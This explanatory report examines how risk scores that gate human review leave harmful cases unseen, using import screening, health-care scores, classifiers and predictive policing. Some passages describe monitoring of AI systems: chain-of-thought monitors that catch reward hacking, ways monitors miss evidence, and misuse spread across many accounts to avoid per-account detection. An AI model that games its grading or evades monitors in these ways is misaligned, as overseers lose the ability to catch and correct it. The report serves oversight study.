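# Blind Spots Created When Risk Scores Decide Which Cases Get Human Oversight

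## How a risk score decides which cases people review

Risk-based triage uses an automated score to choose which cases a person examines. Tax agencies, banks, customs services, social media platforms and AI developers do this because they handle far more returns, payments, parcels, posts and transcripts than their staff could review. A program gives each case a risk score, a number or level that should rise with the chance or severity of harm. Cases at or above some threshold go to a person. The rest form the low-score bin, and normally nobody reviews them. Some of these are harmful too, but it is hard to tell how many, because an organisation mostly learns that a case was harmful by having someone look at it.

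The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a pipeline of this kind for imported goods. It made decisions on 58 million import lines in 2024 and 75 million in 2025, where a line is one product on an import declaration. A program called PREDICT scores each line for risk. According to FDA's privacy assessment of the program, *OII Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Tracking* (2026), lines with a relatively low risk estimate enter the country without further review, and higher-risk lines go to staff called Entry Reviewers. PREDICT is a rules engine that uses no AI, and a branch of the agency maintains its rules.

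In 2023, American shops were selling pouches of cinnamon applesauce from Ecuador that contained extremely high doses of lead. The pouches had arrived through Miami and Baltimore, and *Lead-Tainted Applesauce Pouches Sailed Through Gaps in US Food Safety System*, an investigation by The Examination, The New York Times and El Universo, found no indication that anyone tested them there. Routine blood screening of two small children in North Carolina led to the discovery. Their parents came to suspect the one food that only the children ate, state health officials tested it, and the FDA then acted. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that the applesauce poisoned more than 400 infants and toddlers. The FDA does not release PREDICT scores, according to its *Entry Screening Systems and Tools*, so nobody outside the agency can say whether those shipments scored low, or scored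 high and got past a reviewer.

### From incoming case to action

The pipeline starts with incoming cases. For example, US customs sends data to the FDA on shipments that contain goods the agency regulates, and the FDA's systems screen everything that arrives electronically. A scoring system's coverage is the share of all cases it examines.

PREDICT then calculates a risk score and a percentile rank from the product's inherent risk, its country of origin, the compliance history of the firms involved, laboratory results, recalls and import alerts. According to FDA's *Entry Review*, products with complete, accurate and valid data may receive a lower score. Other pipelines use statistical models instead of rules. AI developers use a monitor, which is an AI model or classifier that reads another model's transcripts or actions and flags suspicious ones.

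The scores are then used to select cases for review, through either a fixed threshold or a ranked queue. With a fixed threshold, the number of cases for review rises and falls with the traffic. With a ranked queue, people start at the highest score and work down until they run out of time or reach a stopping rule, so the threshold is the score at which they stop. Lawyers who must find the relevant documents for a lawsuit often work this way. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for specialists in electronic evidence, describes software that gives reviewers the highest-scoring unread documents, learns from their decisions and rescores the rest. Reviewers might stop when the share of relevant documents drops sharply.

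The share of cases that people review can change a lot in a short time. In 2014, the FDA's systems automatically released 26 percent of entries. In 2016, after customs had moved to a new data system, they automatically released 62 percent of lines. A follow-up to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Imported Food Safety* (2016) recorded this change.

Cases can also reach a human reviewer by routes other than a risk score. The FDA sends reviewers entries with missing information, and it selects some products for examination as routine surveillance. That sampling has stopped some leaded cinnamon at the border but, according to the FDA's *Post-Incident Response Activities*, it covers only a small subset of imports.

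Some pipelines use a second-stage filter, an automated step that discards some flagged cases before a person sees them. The FDA's import review, as publicly described, has no such filter and sends a human every electronic entry that the system does not release. Legal review often has one. A keyword search selects documents, and ranking software then discards some of them. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, advise avoiding this combination where cost allows, for arithmetic reasons explained below.

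In the last step, a human reviewer at the FDA checks the submitted data against internal databases and can release the product, ask for documents, order an examination or a sample, or request detention. According to GAO, the FDA physically examines only about 1 percent of imported food each year.

### Where harmful cases drop out

A harmful case can drop out of the pipeline at four points. The system may never score it or may give it a low score, a later step may discard it after it is flagged, or a reviewer may read it and judge it harmless.

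An unscored case is one that never went through the scoring system because of an exemption, a sampling scheme or a fault. For more than 30 years, US customs could release low-value shipments of certain FDA-regulated goods without any FDA review. *De Minimis Imports of FDA-Regulated Goods Must Be Submitted for Review*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists cosmetics, dinnerware and many foods among these goods. Improving PREDICT's rules could not have helped with parcels whose data never reached FDA. Customs rescinded the exemption on July 9, 2025, and FDA now requires review of every entry regardless of quantity or value.

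Figures on harmful cases that scored low are rarer, but US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) produced some for sea cargo. Its targeting system labels each shipment low, medium or high risk, and its policy generally requires officers to hold high-risk shipments for examination. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012) reports that, among shipments in which an examination found a potential threat from summer 2011 to spring 2012, the system had labelled 6.3 percent high risk and 93.7 percent medium or low. Inspectors had never found a terrorist weapon in a container, so CBP defined "potential threat" loosely, counting shipments that it believed resembled one in some respect. Even so, if the high-risk label had been the only way to get a shipment examined, about fifteen in sixteen of these shipments would have gone through unexamined.

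A harmful case can also be lost after the score flags it, which is a different kind of failure from the score missing it. A second-stage filter saves reviewers from false alarms, but every harmful case it discards is one that the first stage had caught. Officers could also drop flagged cases, because CBP's policy let them waive the examination of a high-risk shipment, though it told them to do so judiciously. Sometimes a flag doesn't stop a case from going ahead. An inspector general found that in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 CBP did not always keep high-risk air cargo off planes until carriers had resolved its queries, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*.

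Reviewers also get cases wrong. Drawing on several studies of legal review, Grossman and Cormack expect a competent reviewer to recognise at most about 70 percent of the relevant documents they review. That figure may not apply to food imports or bank payments, but it does make it unsafe to assume that reviewers will recognise every harmful case they open.

### Scores as advice and scores as gates

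CBP and the FDA use their scores differently. At five of the six CBP targeting units that GAO visited, officers reviewed the data on all arriving shipments, whatever the score, so the score served only as advice. A score is a gate when it determines whether anyone looks at the case at all.

A risk score can advise reviewers on some cases and decide others. The FDA describes PREDICT as a source of recommendations to Entry Reviewers, which is accurate for the lines that reach a reviewer. But when PREDICT releases a line, no reviewer accepts or refuses the recommendation.

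When a score is only advice, a CBP officer reading a low-scoring declaration may remember a similar recent seizure and pull the container anyway. The officer can't catch such an error when the score acts as a gate, deciding which declarations get reviewed, because they never see the declaration. People can also rely too heavily on advisory scores or ignore them, but this report is about scores used as gates.

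### The measures, in a million cases

The measures can be defined using an invented example. An organisation receives 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are harmful. It scores every case, and its staff read the 10,000 with the highest scores. They find 800 harmful cases, assuming for now that they make no mistakes.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by a person | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
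| Low-score bin | 200 | 989,800 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1 percent. Precision is the share of reviewed cases that prove harmful, 800 in 10,000, or 8 percent. Recall is the share of all harmful cases that the pipeline finds, 800 in 1,000, or 80 percent. The 200 harmful cases that nobody read are misses. The elusion rate, a term from legal document review, is the share of cases in the low-score bin that are misses, 200 in 990,000, or about 0.02 percent.

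The organisation can therefore say that 99.98 percent of the cases it skipped were harmless, while a critic can say that it missed one in five harmful cases. Both statements are correct, because the 200 harmful cases it missed make up about 0.02 percent of the 990,000 skipped cases but 20 percent of the 1,000 harmful ones.

The organisation's figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because 99.9 percent of the skipped cases would have been harmless even if the staff had read none at all. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a document collection in which 1 percent is relevant. A review that marks every document irrelevant finds nothing, yet it has an elusion rate of 1 percent and an accuracy of 99 percent. An elusion rate becomes useful when someone multiplies it by the number of cases skipped to get the number of harmful cases missed (0.0202 percent of 990,000 is 200), and compares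 that with the number found.

Formal guarantees can mislead in the same way. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the example of a collection in which 1 percent of the items are relevant. If an audit certifies that the missed relevant items make up at most 0.5 percent of the whole collection, it guarantees a recall of only one half, even though the limit sounds strict.

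Precision also misleads people, who tend to read it as a sign that the search is going well. Organisations always have this figure because reviewers produce it in the course of their work. In a 1985 study that Grossman and Cormack describe, Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant ones. Across 51 topics, their precision averaged 79 percent, but their recall averaged 20 percent.

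The figures so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they recognise only 70 percent of the 800 harmful cases they read, they find 560, and recall falls from 80 to 56 percent. The elusion rate is still 0.02 percent because the low-score bin has not changed. Reviewers read and passed the 240 additional missed cases, so no sample of unread cases will find them.

The ACEDS article, whose author works for an e-discovery firm and advises plaintiffs, quotes the law firm Redgrave's June 2026 study of a document review for a federal regulatory matter. A sample from the software's discard pile contained no relevant documents, which implied a recall of 100 percent. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the pipeline had treated each document, and the estimate fell to 64 percent. Contract reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and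 the software had learned from those decisions.

Losses also compound from one stage to the next, which is the basis for Grossman and Cormack's advice on keyword searches. If the search, the ranking software and the reviewer each keep 70 percent of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process finds about 34 percent.

### What triage buys

Suppose the organisation in the example distrusts its score and has the same staff read 10,000 cases at random instead. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, they would find about 10 harmful cases, compared with the 800 they found using the score. They would have to read about 800,000 random cases to find that many. Dropping the score would therefore increase the number of missed harmful cases from 200 to about 990.

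Real scores do help, though the evidence is less clear than in the example. GAO reported that in a 2007 pilot, PREDICT made the FDA better at identifying products it considers high risk while letting a greater share of low-risk products through without manual review. GAO later analyzed data from 2012 to 2014 and found that imported food with higher scores was more likely to violate safety standards or labelling requirements. That comparison could include only food that inspectors examined, which is a small and far from random share of imported food.

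The eighty-fold advantage is also specific to the example. In CBP's sea cargo figures, the system had labelled 6.3 percent of the threatening shipments high risk, compared with 3.6 percent of the examined shipments that turned out to be harmless. A score that separates the two groups so weakly gives a much smaller advantage, and an organisation that looked only at its high-risk cases would have trouble telling whether its score was strong or weak.

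The case for triage is strong wherever the score is reasonably accurate, and reading every case is usually not an option anyway. But triage can miss harmful cases, and further study of the 10,000 reviewed cases cannot show how many. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from inside the selected set, however many there are, put no useful limit on what lies outside it. To find out, staff have to read cases from the low-score bin. In the example, they found one harmful case in every 12 or 13 they read at the top of the ranking. In the low-score bin, one case in every 4,950 is harmful, so reviewing another 10,000 at random would turn up about two.

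## Why harmful cases receive low scores

Harmful cases score low for several reasons, and the right fix depends on the reason. Some score just below the threshold, so reviewers would catch them by reading a few more cases. Others rank near the bottom, among the cases that look safest.

### The score predicts a stand-in for the harm

Developers train a scoring model to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. Often nobody has recorded the harm itself, so developers use a related measure that is already in a database. The score then ranks cases by that measure, and a very harmful case with a low value on it ends up near the bottom, even if the model predicts the label perfectly.

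The best-documented example comes from American health care, where many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

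The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors background data and asked whether the programme would help. It did not ask doctors about patients below the 55th percentile, so those patients were the low-score bin.

The model was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients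 with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues link this difference to poorer access to care, lower trust and discrimination.

The researchers simulated a score without this racial gap in illness by replacing healthier White patients above a cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real score has to predict, so a replacement score would probably achieve less. When the researchers trained their own models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent for the model trained to predict cost and 26.7 percent for the model trained to predict chronic conditions.

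Doctors corrected little of the racial bias in the risk scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost was more effective than relying on doctors, and reduced the bias by 84 percent.

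*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a mismeasured stand-in is harder to detect than other kinds. A routine accuracy check compares the score with its label, and the cost score passes that check. Finding the problem requires a second measure that is closer to the harm.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that care programmes still commonly rank patients by predicted cost or hospital use. The study examined clinics in Washington State that switched to ranking patients by how much the programme was likely to help them. Emergency visits and hospital stays fell by 92.4 per 1,000 member-months relative to clinics that kept the old ranking. The clinics were not randomly selected, and several of the authors work for the company that provides the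 service. The new ranking also covered only the 30 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, so it could not raise the priority of anyone whom the risk score had placed below that cutoff.

### The training data contain no such harm

A scoring model may be trained to predict the right label, but on data with no examples of a particular kind of harm. It learns which features separate the harmful training cases from the harmless ones. If a new kind of harmful case has none of those features, it resembles the harmless majority and gets a very low score.

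*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls a model's confident errors "unknown unknowns". Its example is a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Developers can overlook rare kinds of hate speech; real examples include hatred of dwarves and of data miners. The firm usually doesn't learn of these errors, whereas a bank often learns of missed card fraud when the customer complains.

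Random checks find few such errors, as in the million-case example above. In the hate speech illustration, people must inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier let through. Organisations therefore often check the cases where the model is least certain, but these checks miss the errors it makes confidently.

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web addresses they expected the classifier to get wrong. Workers immediately saw how the classifier labeled each page and earned up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed. In an early version, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier labeled hateful, because those were easier to find. The researchers then made the search for missed hate speech a separate task and paid more for errors the classifier made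 with higher confidence.

For comparison, other people inspected a sample spread evenly across the range of scores. They found errors in 9 percent of pages for the hate speech classifier, while 27 percent of the workers' submissions were errors. For an adult content classifier, the figures were 16 percent and just over 25 percent. The workers went looking for failures, so these figures are not miss rates. More tellingly, a quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100 percent confidence, whereas most errors in the comparison sample were near the decision boundary.

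The workers' finds also had patterns in common. A new model trained on some of them classified the others well, which suggests that the original classifier had missed whole types of page, not just a few odd ones. But the new model did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and the reverse was also true. Classifiers have improved greatly since 2011, so the percentages are dated, but a current system can still lack training examples of a new harm.

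### The decisive information is not in the case file

Two cases with identical files get identical scores, however good the model is. Suppose two importers with similar records declare the same product from the same country, and one shipment contains lead. A score computed from the declarations and the firms' histories can't distinguish the shipments unless the data include an earlier test or recall that revealed the difference.

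*Limits to prediction*, a Princeton University reading, describes unobserved inputs as missing columns in a dataset. More training examples add rows but don't add the missing columns. Its example is a crime whose plans exist only in the minds of the people who intend to commit it.

Sometimes an organisation can obtain the data its risk score lacks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, studied reward hacking by OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks. In reward hacking, an AI model earns credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, could be far more effective than one that had only its actions and outputs.

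Access to the reasoning does not guarantee an accurate score. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues show that a monitor can work only if the reasoning carries some information about the output, but that this is not sufficient. The monitor may fail to extract the information or may misjudge what it extracts. A harmful transcript can therefore score low because the evidence is absent or because the monitor missed or misjudged it, and only the first problem calls for more data.

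### Harm spread over many cases

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, faced a different difficulty when it released a feature in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website doesn't show whether the user is testing the site's design or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by using many thousands of clicks to fake interest in their adverts.

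A classifier that scores one interaction at a time will give each click a low score. Counting the flags on each user's account doesn't help either, because there are no flags to count. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe Anthropic's solution, which adds a system that examines a user's interactions together:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments and image data that the model processes) to a few hundred, recording what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
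2. The summaries are short enough for a model to read hundreds of them at once. It writes a report on the overall pattern, usually for one user, with an analysis of possible harms and references to representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns the report to a harm tier, using definitions and examples that staff have written. This tier determines which reports go to a person.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

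In the second step, hundreds of identical clicks appear together and look like a click farm. The system can also catch some harms outside the written definitions, because it is instructed to flag openly harmful use even when no definition covers it. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96 percent accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough. The evidence on reports about users is weaker. Sumers and colleagues measured precision and recall against the judgment of reviewers who had started from the report, so a reviewer would probably have agreed with a report that made a harmful user look harmless.

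Grouping by user also fails when one operation uses many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, an ordinary request that became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic has since built tools that look for coordination between accounts.

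### Conditions change after the score was fitted

A score reflects the cases its developers had when they built it. Later, the mix of cases may change, or a feature may no longer indicate the same level of risk. For example, a food supplier with ten clean years keeps its good record for a while after it starts buying a contaminated ingredient.

The mix of cases being scored can change abruptly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic was already tracking the campaign, but a score fitted to the previous week's traffic could have been out of date by the next day. The FDA's mix of imports changed just as suddenly when the exemption for low-value parcels ended in July 2025, and rules written for the earlier mix may not rank the new one as well. Some changes are deliberate, since people who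 learn which cases score low can imitate them.

### Does calibration make low-scored cases safe to skip?

An organisation might reply that it knows some low-scored cases are harmful, and that its score predicts how many. This defence is reasonable if the score is calibrated, meaning that the share of harmful cases at each score equals that score. For instance, 2 percent of the cases that score 2 percent are harmful. Let S be a case's score and Q its true probability of being harmful, given everything in its file. The score is calibrated if the average of Q among cases with score s is s, or E[Q | S = s] = s.

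Only the average has to be right. Suppose 100,000 cases all score 0.1 percent. Calibration predicts 100 harmful cases among them, and suppose there are exactly 100. They could still be distributed like this:

| | Cases | True risk | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All others | 99,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole bin | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A person who read the group of 1,000 would find all 100 harmful cases, while a person who read 1,000 random cases from the bin would expect to find one. The score is perfectly calibrated, but if the organisation's threshold is 5 percent, the score excludes a group that the organisation should be reading under its own rule.

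*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this error, which statisticians call grouping loss. Grouping loss measures how much the true risk varies among cases with the same score. When harm is rare, standard accuracy measures can make it look trivial. One such measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, where harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0. In the example, the Brier score is 0.000999. Perfect risk scores, 10 percent for the group and zero for everyone else, would reduce it only to 0.000900.

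Perez-Lebel and colleagues detect grouping loss by dividing cases that share a score into regions with similar features and comparing how often the outcome occurs in each. This gives a minimum estimate of the grouping loss, because it misses variation within each region. They found grouping loss in widely used types of image and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same approach to language models' confidence in their own answers.

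Grouping loss also means that a calibrated score can lose its calibration when the mix of cases changes. If the risky group in the example grows from 1,000 to 5,000 cases and nothing else changes, the bin will contain 500 harmful cases out of 104,000. The true rate is then 0.48 percent, nearly five times the score.

A stronger requirement would remove some of these hidden groups. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out that a predictor can be calibrated while giving every member of a group the group's average. They propose multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a large collection, such as all groups defined by a combination of four attributes. They prove that developers can adjust any predictor to meet this requirement without making it less accurate overall.

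Multicalibration has limits that matter for rare harms. The groups must be reasonably large, and the number of labelled examples needed rises steeply as they shrink. With an error tolerance of one percentage point, cases scored at 0.1 percent could have a true rate of 1.1 percent, or 1,100 harmful cases per 100,000 instead of 100. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) adds that the method can overlook groups that nobody specified in advance. Multicalibration also cannot protect a group if the information that distinguishes it is missing from the file.

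If a score is calibrated, adding up the scores of all the skipped cases gives the expected number of harmful cases among them, which an organisation can use to decide how many staff it needs. But the score must be calibrated to the harm itself. The hospital's score was well calibrated to cost, and it still ranked sick patients too low. The score must also be calibrated to current cases, and somebody must have checked its low end by reviewing low-scored cases. Even then, an organisation cannot tell from the total which cases are harmful, whether they share a feature that would make them easy to find, or how severe the harm is.

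### Ranking errors and thresholds set too high

A harmful case may go unread because the threshold is too high or because the ranking is wrong. If the threshold is too high, the case scores above most harmless ones but just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly will send the case to review. If the ranking is wrong, the case scores below many harmless ones, so lowering the threshold mostly adds harmless cases to the reviewers' queue. In the example of 100,000 cases with equal scores, the organisation would have to read all of them to be sure of reaching the risky group. Adding a feature that identifies the group would take far less work.

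The main problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, was that it ranked patients poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an independent test on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 50 percent. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Together, the published figures imply that it flagged about 18 percent of hospitalisations and caught 33 percent of the sepsis. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 18 percent. Lowering the alert threshold would have caught more episodes, but with even more false alarms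 for each one found.

Organisations often look for missed cases with below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of cases just under the threshold. This can show that the threshold is too high. It would not find the pages that the hate speech classifier rated harmless with complete confidence, because those pages have the lowest scores.

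## What review records leave out, with evidence from policing

When an organisation reviews only its high-scoring cases, its data have selective labels, meaning they show the true outcome only for the cases someone chose to examine. The same problem arose in medicine long before it did in machine learning. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, the results distort estimates of how well a cheaper screening method detects disease. Medical statisticians were studying this as verification bias by 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

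Let S be a case's score, τ the threshold, and Y the true outcome, with Y = 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let O = 1 if a person reviews the case and 0 otherwise. With a strict threshold, O = 1 only when S ≥ τ, and every such case is reviewed. The organisation observes Y only when O = 1. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this version of the problem, in which the model's score determines which outcomes anyone sees.

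The organisation can compute precision, P(Y = 1 | S ≥ τ), from its records if reviewers make no mistakes. To compute recall, P(S ≥ τ | Y = 1), it would also need the number of harmful cases that score below τ, and the records contain nothing about those cases.

### Two worlds with the same records

In the million-case example, staff read 10,000 cases and found 800 harmful ones, and the low-score bin held 200 more. Here is that example beside one in which the bin holds 2,000 harmful cases.

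| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases read | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful cases found | 800 | 800 |
| Precision | 8% | 8% |
| Harmful cases in the low-score bin | 200 | 2,000 |
| Elusion rate | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| Recall | 80% | 29% |

Staff open the same files and make the same decisions in both worlds. The unread cases can also have the same scores, so the organisation cannot tell which world it is in. Its records are consistent with any number of harmful cases among the unread ones, from zero to 990,000, so recall could be anywhere from 100 percent down to less than 0.1 percent.

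Tracking the figures over time doesn't reveal the missed harm either. If a new kind of harm spreads and all of it scores low, the organisation can move from World A to World B over a year while its monthly precision stays at 8 percent.

### Estimating recall without reading the low-score bin

Researchers have tried several ways to get around this gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases them, so bail records lack outcomes for the people judges thought riskiest. Triage records have the same problem, except that the missing outcomes are for the cases that looked safest.

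The method in that paper, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because their outcomes are on record. A model then picks which of them to detain, riskiest first, until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The last step compares the remaining defendants' failures to appear with those under the stricter judge. This avoids guessing what detained people would have done, but the comparison is fair only if the judges see similar defendants.

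Contraction depends on some reviewers being more lenient than others, and a score used as a gate removes that variation. If every office stops reading at a score of 60, there is no lenient reviewer to learn from. If one office had read down to 40, its files would show what lies between 40 and 60, but not below 40. The problem is still open, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) presents it as the core difficulty that new evaluation methods must address.

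Another approach is to reweight the records. If staff reviewed one in ten cases of some type, each reviewed case can stand for ten, so finding three harmful cases suggests there are about thirty in total. The weight is one divided by the case's chance of review. But below a strict threshold that chance is zero, so there are no reviewed cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that selective labels often prevent reweighting from working for this reason, even when the file contains everything relevant to the outcome. A model trained on the reviewed cases will still score the others, but only by extrapolating.

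They propose using the human deciders' judgment in place of missing outcomes wherever that judgment is almost unanimous. Their data covered 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which calls deserve investigation. The data showed whether the county removed a child from home within two years, but only for calls that staff had passed on for investigation. The researchers treated a call as harmless if it had less than a 5 percent chance of being passed on. They also built a partly artificial dataset in which staff were right to dismiss the calls they dismissed. In that dataset, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. The method changed little in the real data, because staff dismissed few calls so consistently.

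This borrowing is reasonable at a hotline, where a trained person considered each call. It would be circular for low-score cases that nobody has read, because the only sign that they are harmless is the score the organisation wanted to check.

Outside knowledge can help more. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, point out that untested patients could in principle all have a disease or all be free of it. They narrow this range by assuming that the overall rate of the disease is known from public health research, and that some facts about a patient affect the chance of a test only through the patient's risk. In experiments on artificial data, each assumption generally made the model's estimates more precise and accurate.

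The researchers then applied the model to 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, a large British health database. About 51 percent had a mammogram in the ten years studied, and 3 percent of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers took 2 percent as the rate for all the women, which implies a rate of about 1 percent among those who weren't tested. Out of 10,000 women, 5,100 would be tested and about 153 of them would have cancer. If there were 200 cancers in total, the other 47 would be among the 4,900 untested women.

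The same subtraction would show which world the organisation is in, if it had a reliable and precise base rate. An estimate of between 0.1 and 0.3 percent is compatible with any recall from 27 to 80 percent. Few of the harms that organisations screen for have anything like the decades of research on how common cancer is, so somebody usually has to estimate the base rate by reading a random sample of unread cases.

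### Retraining a score on its own records

Selective labels do more damage when an organisation trains the next version of its score on them. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the retrained model can end up as far from the right one as its design permits. Their proof uses a small example, adapted here to parcels. Suppose that all parcels are harmful, with 90 percent coming from the south and 10 percent from the north. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. A northern parcel scores θ and a southern parcel scores −θ, and inspectors open every parcel that scores zero or more.

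If θ starts slightly above zero, inspectors open only northern parcels and find that every one is harmful. Retraining on those results pushes θ to its maximum, since that fits the observed cases best. This also lowers the predicted probability of harm for southern parcels as far as the model allows. If inspectors had seen all the outcomes, the best value of θ would have been zero, and they would have opened every parcel. Instead, their precision is 100 percent, but they miss 90 percent of the harm.

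The example is contrived, because a model with a separate number for each region would be less likely to make this mistake. The researchers propose keeping the unread cases in the training data and assuming the worst about them, within limits set by outside knowledge. They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the one that full information would produce. The distance shrinks as the organisation sees more outcomes or tightens those limits.

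The best-known evidence on retraining comes from predictive policing, in which software scores small areas of a city by expected crime and police patrol the areas with the highest scores. Here, each area on a given day is a case, and a patrol is the equivalent of a review. Police records leave out crime that officers didn't come across and nobody reported.

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, examined drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer a measure of drug use that doesn't depend on the police. They combined a national survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the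 places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols back to the areas with the most recorded drug crime. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. The algorithm reproduced the pattern already in the data, so this disparity would arise even without a feedback loop.

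To study feedback, the researchers simulated the year again, adding 20 percent to the crime observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and including those extra crimes in the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The researchers assumed the 20 percent rather than measuring how much more crime officers find when they spend longer in a place, so the simulation shows only what would happen if patrols did find more.

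Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the incidents in the data concerned possession. She adds that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, which seems logically right to me.

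 The second simulation draws only on police records and never uses those estimates.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop with a model simple enough to solve. One officer patrols two areas, A and B, and the goal is to divide the officer's time between them in proportion to crime. An urn of coloured balls represents the records.

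1. The urn starts with some red balls for area A and some black balls for area B, which stand for past recorded crime.
2. Each day the system draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area of that colour.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer discovered a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.
4. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

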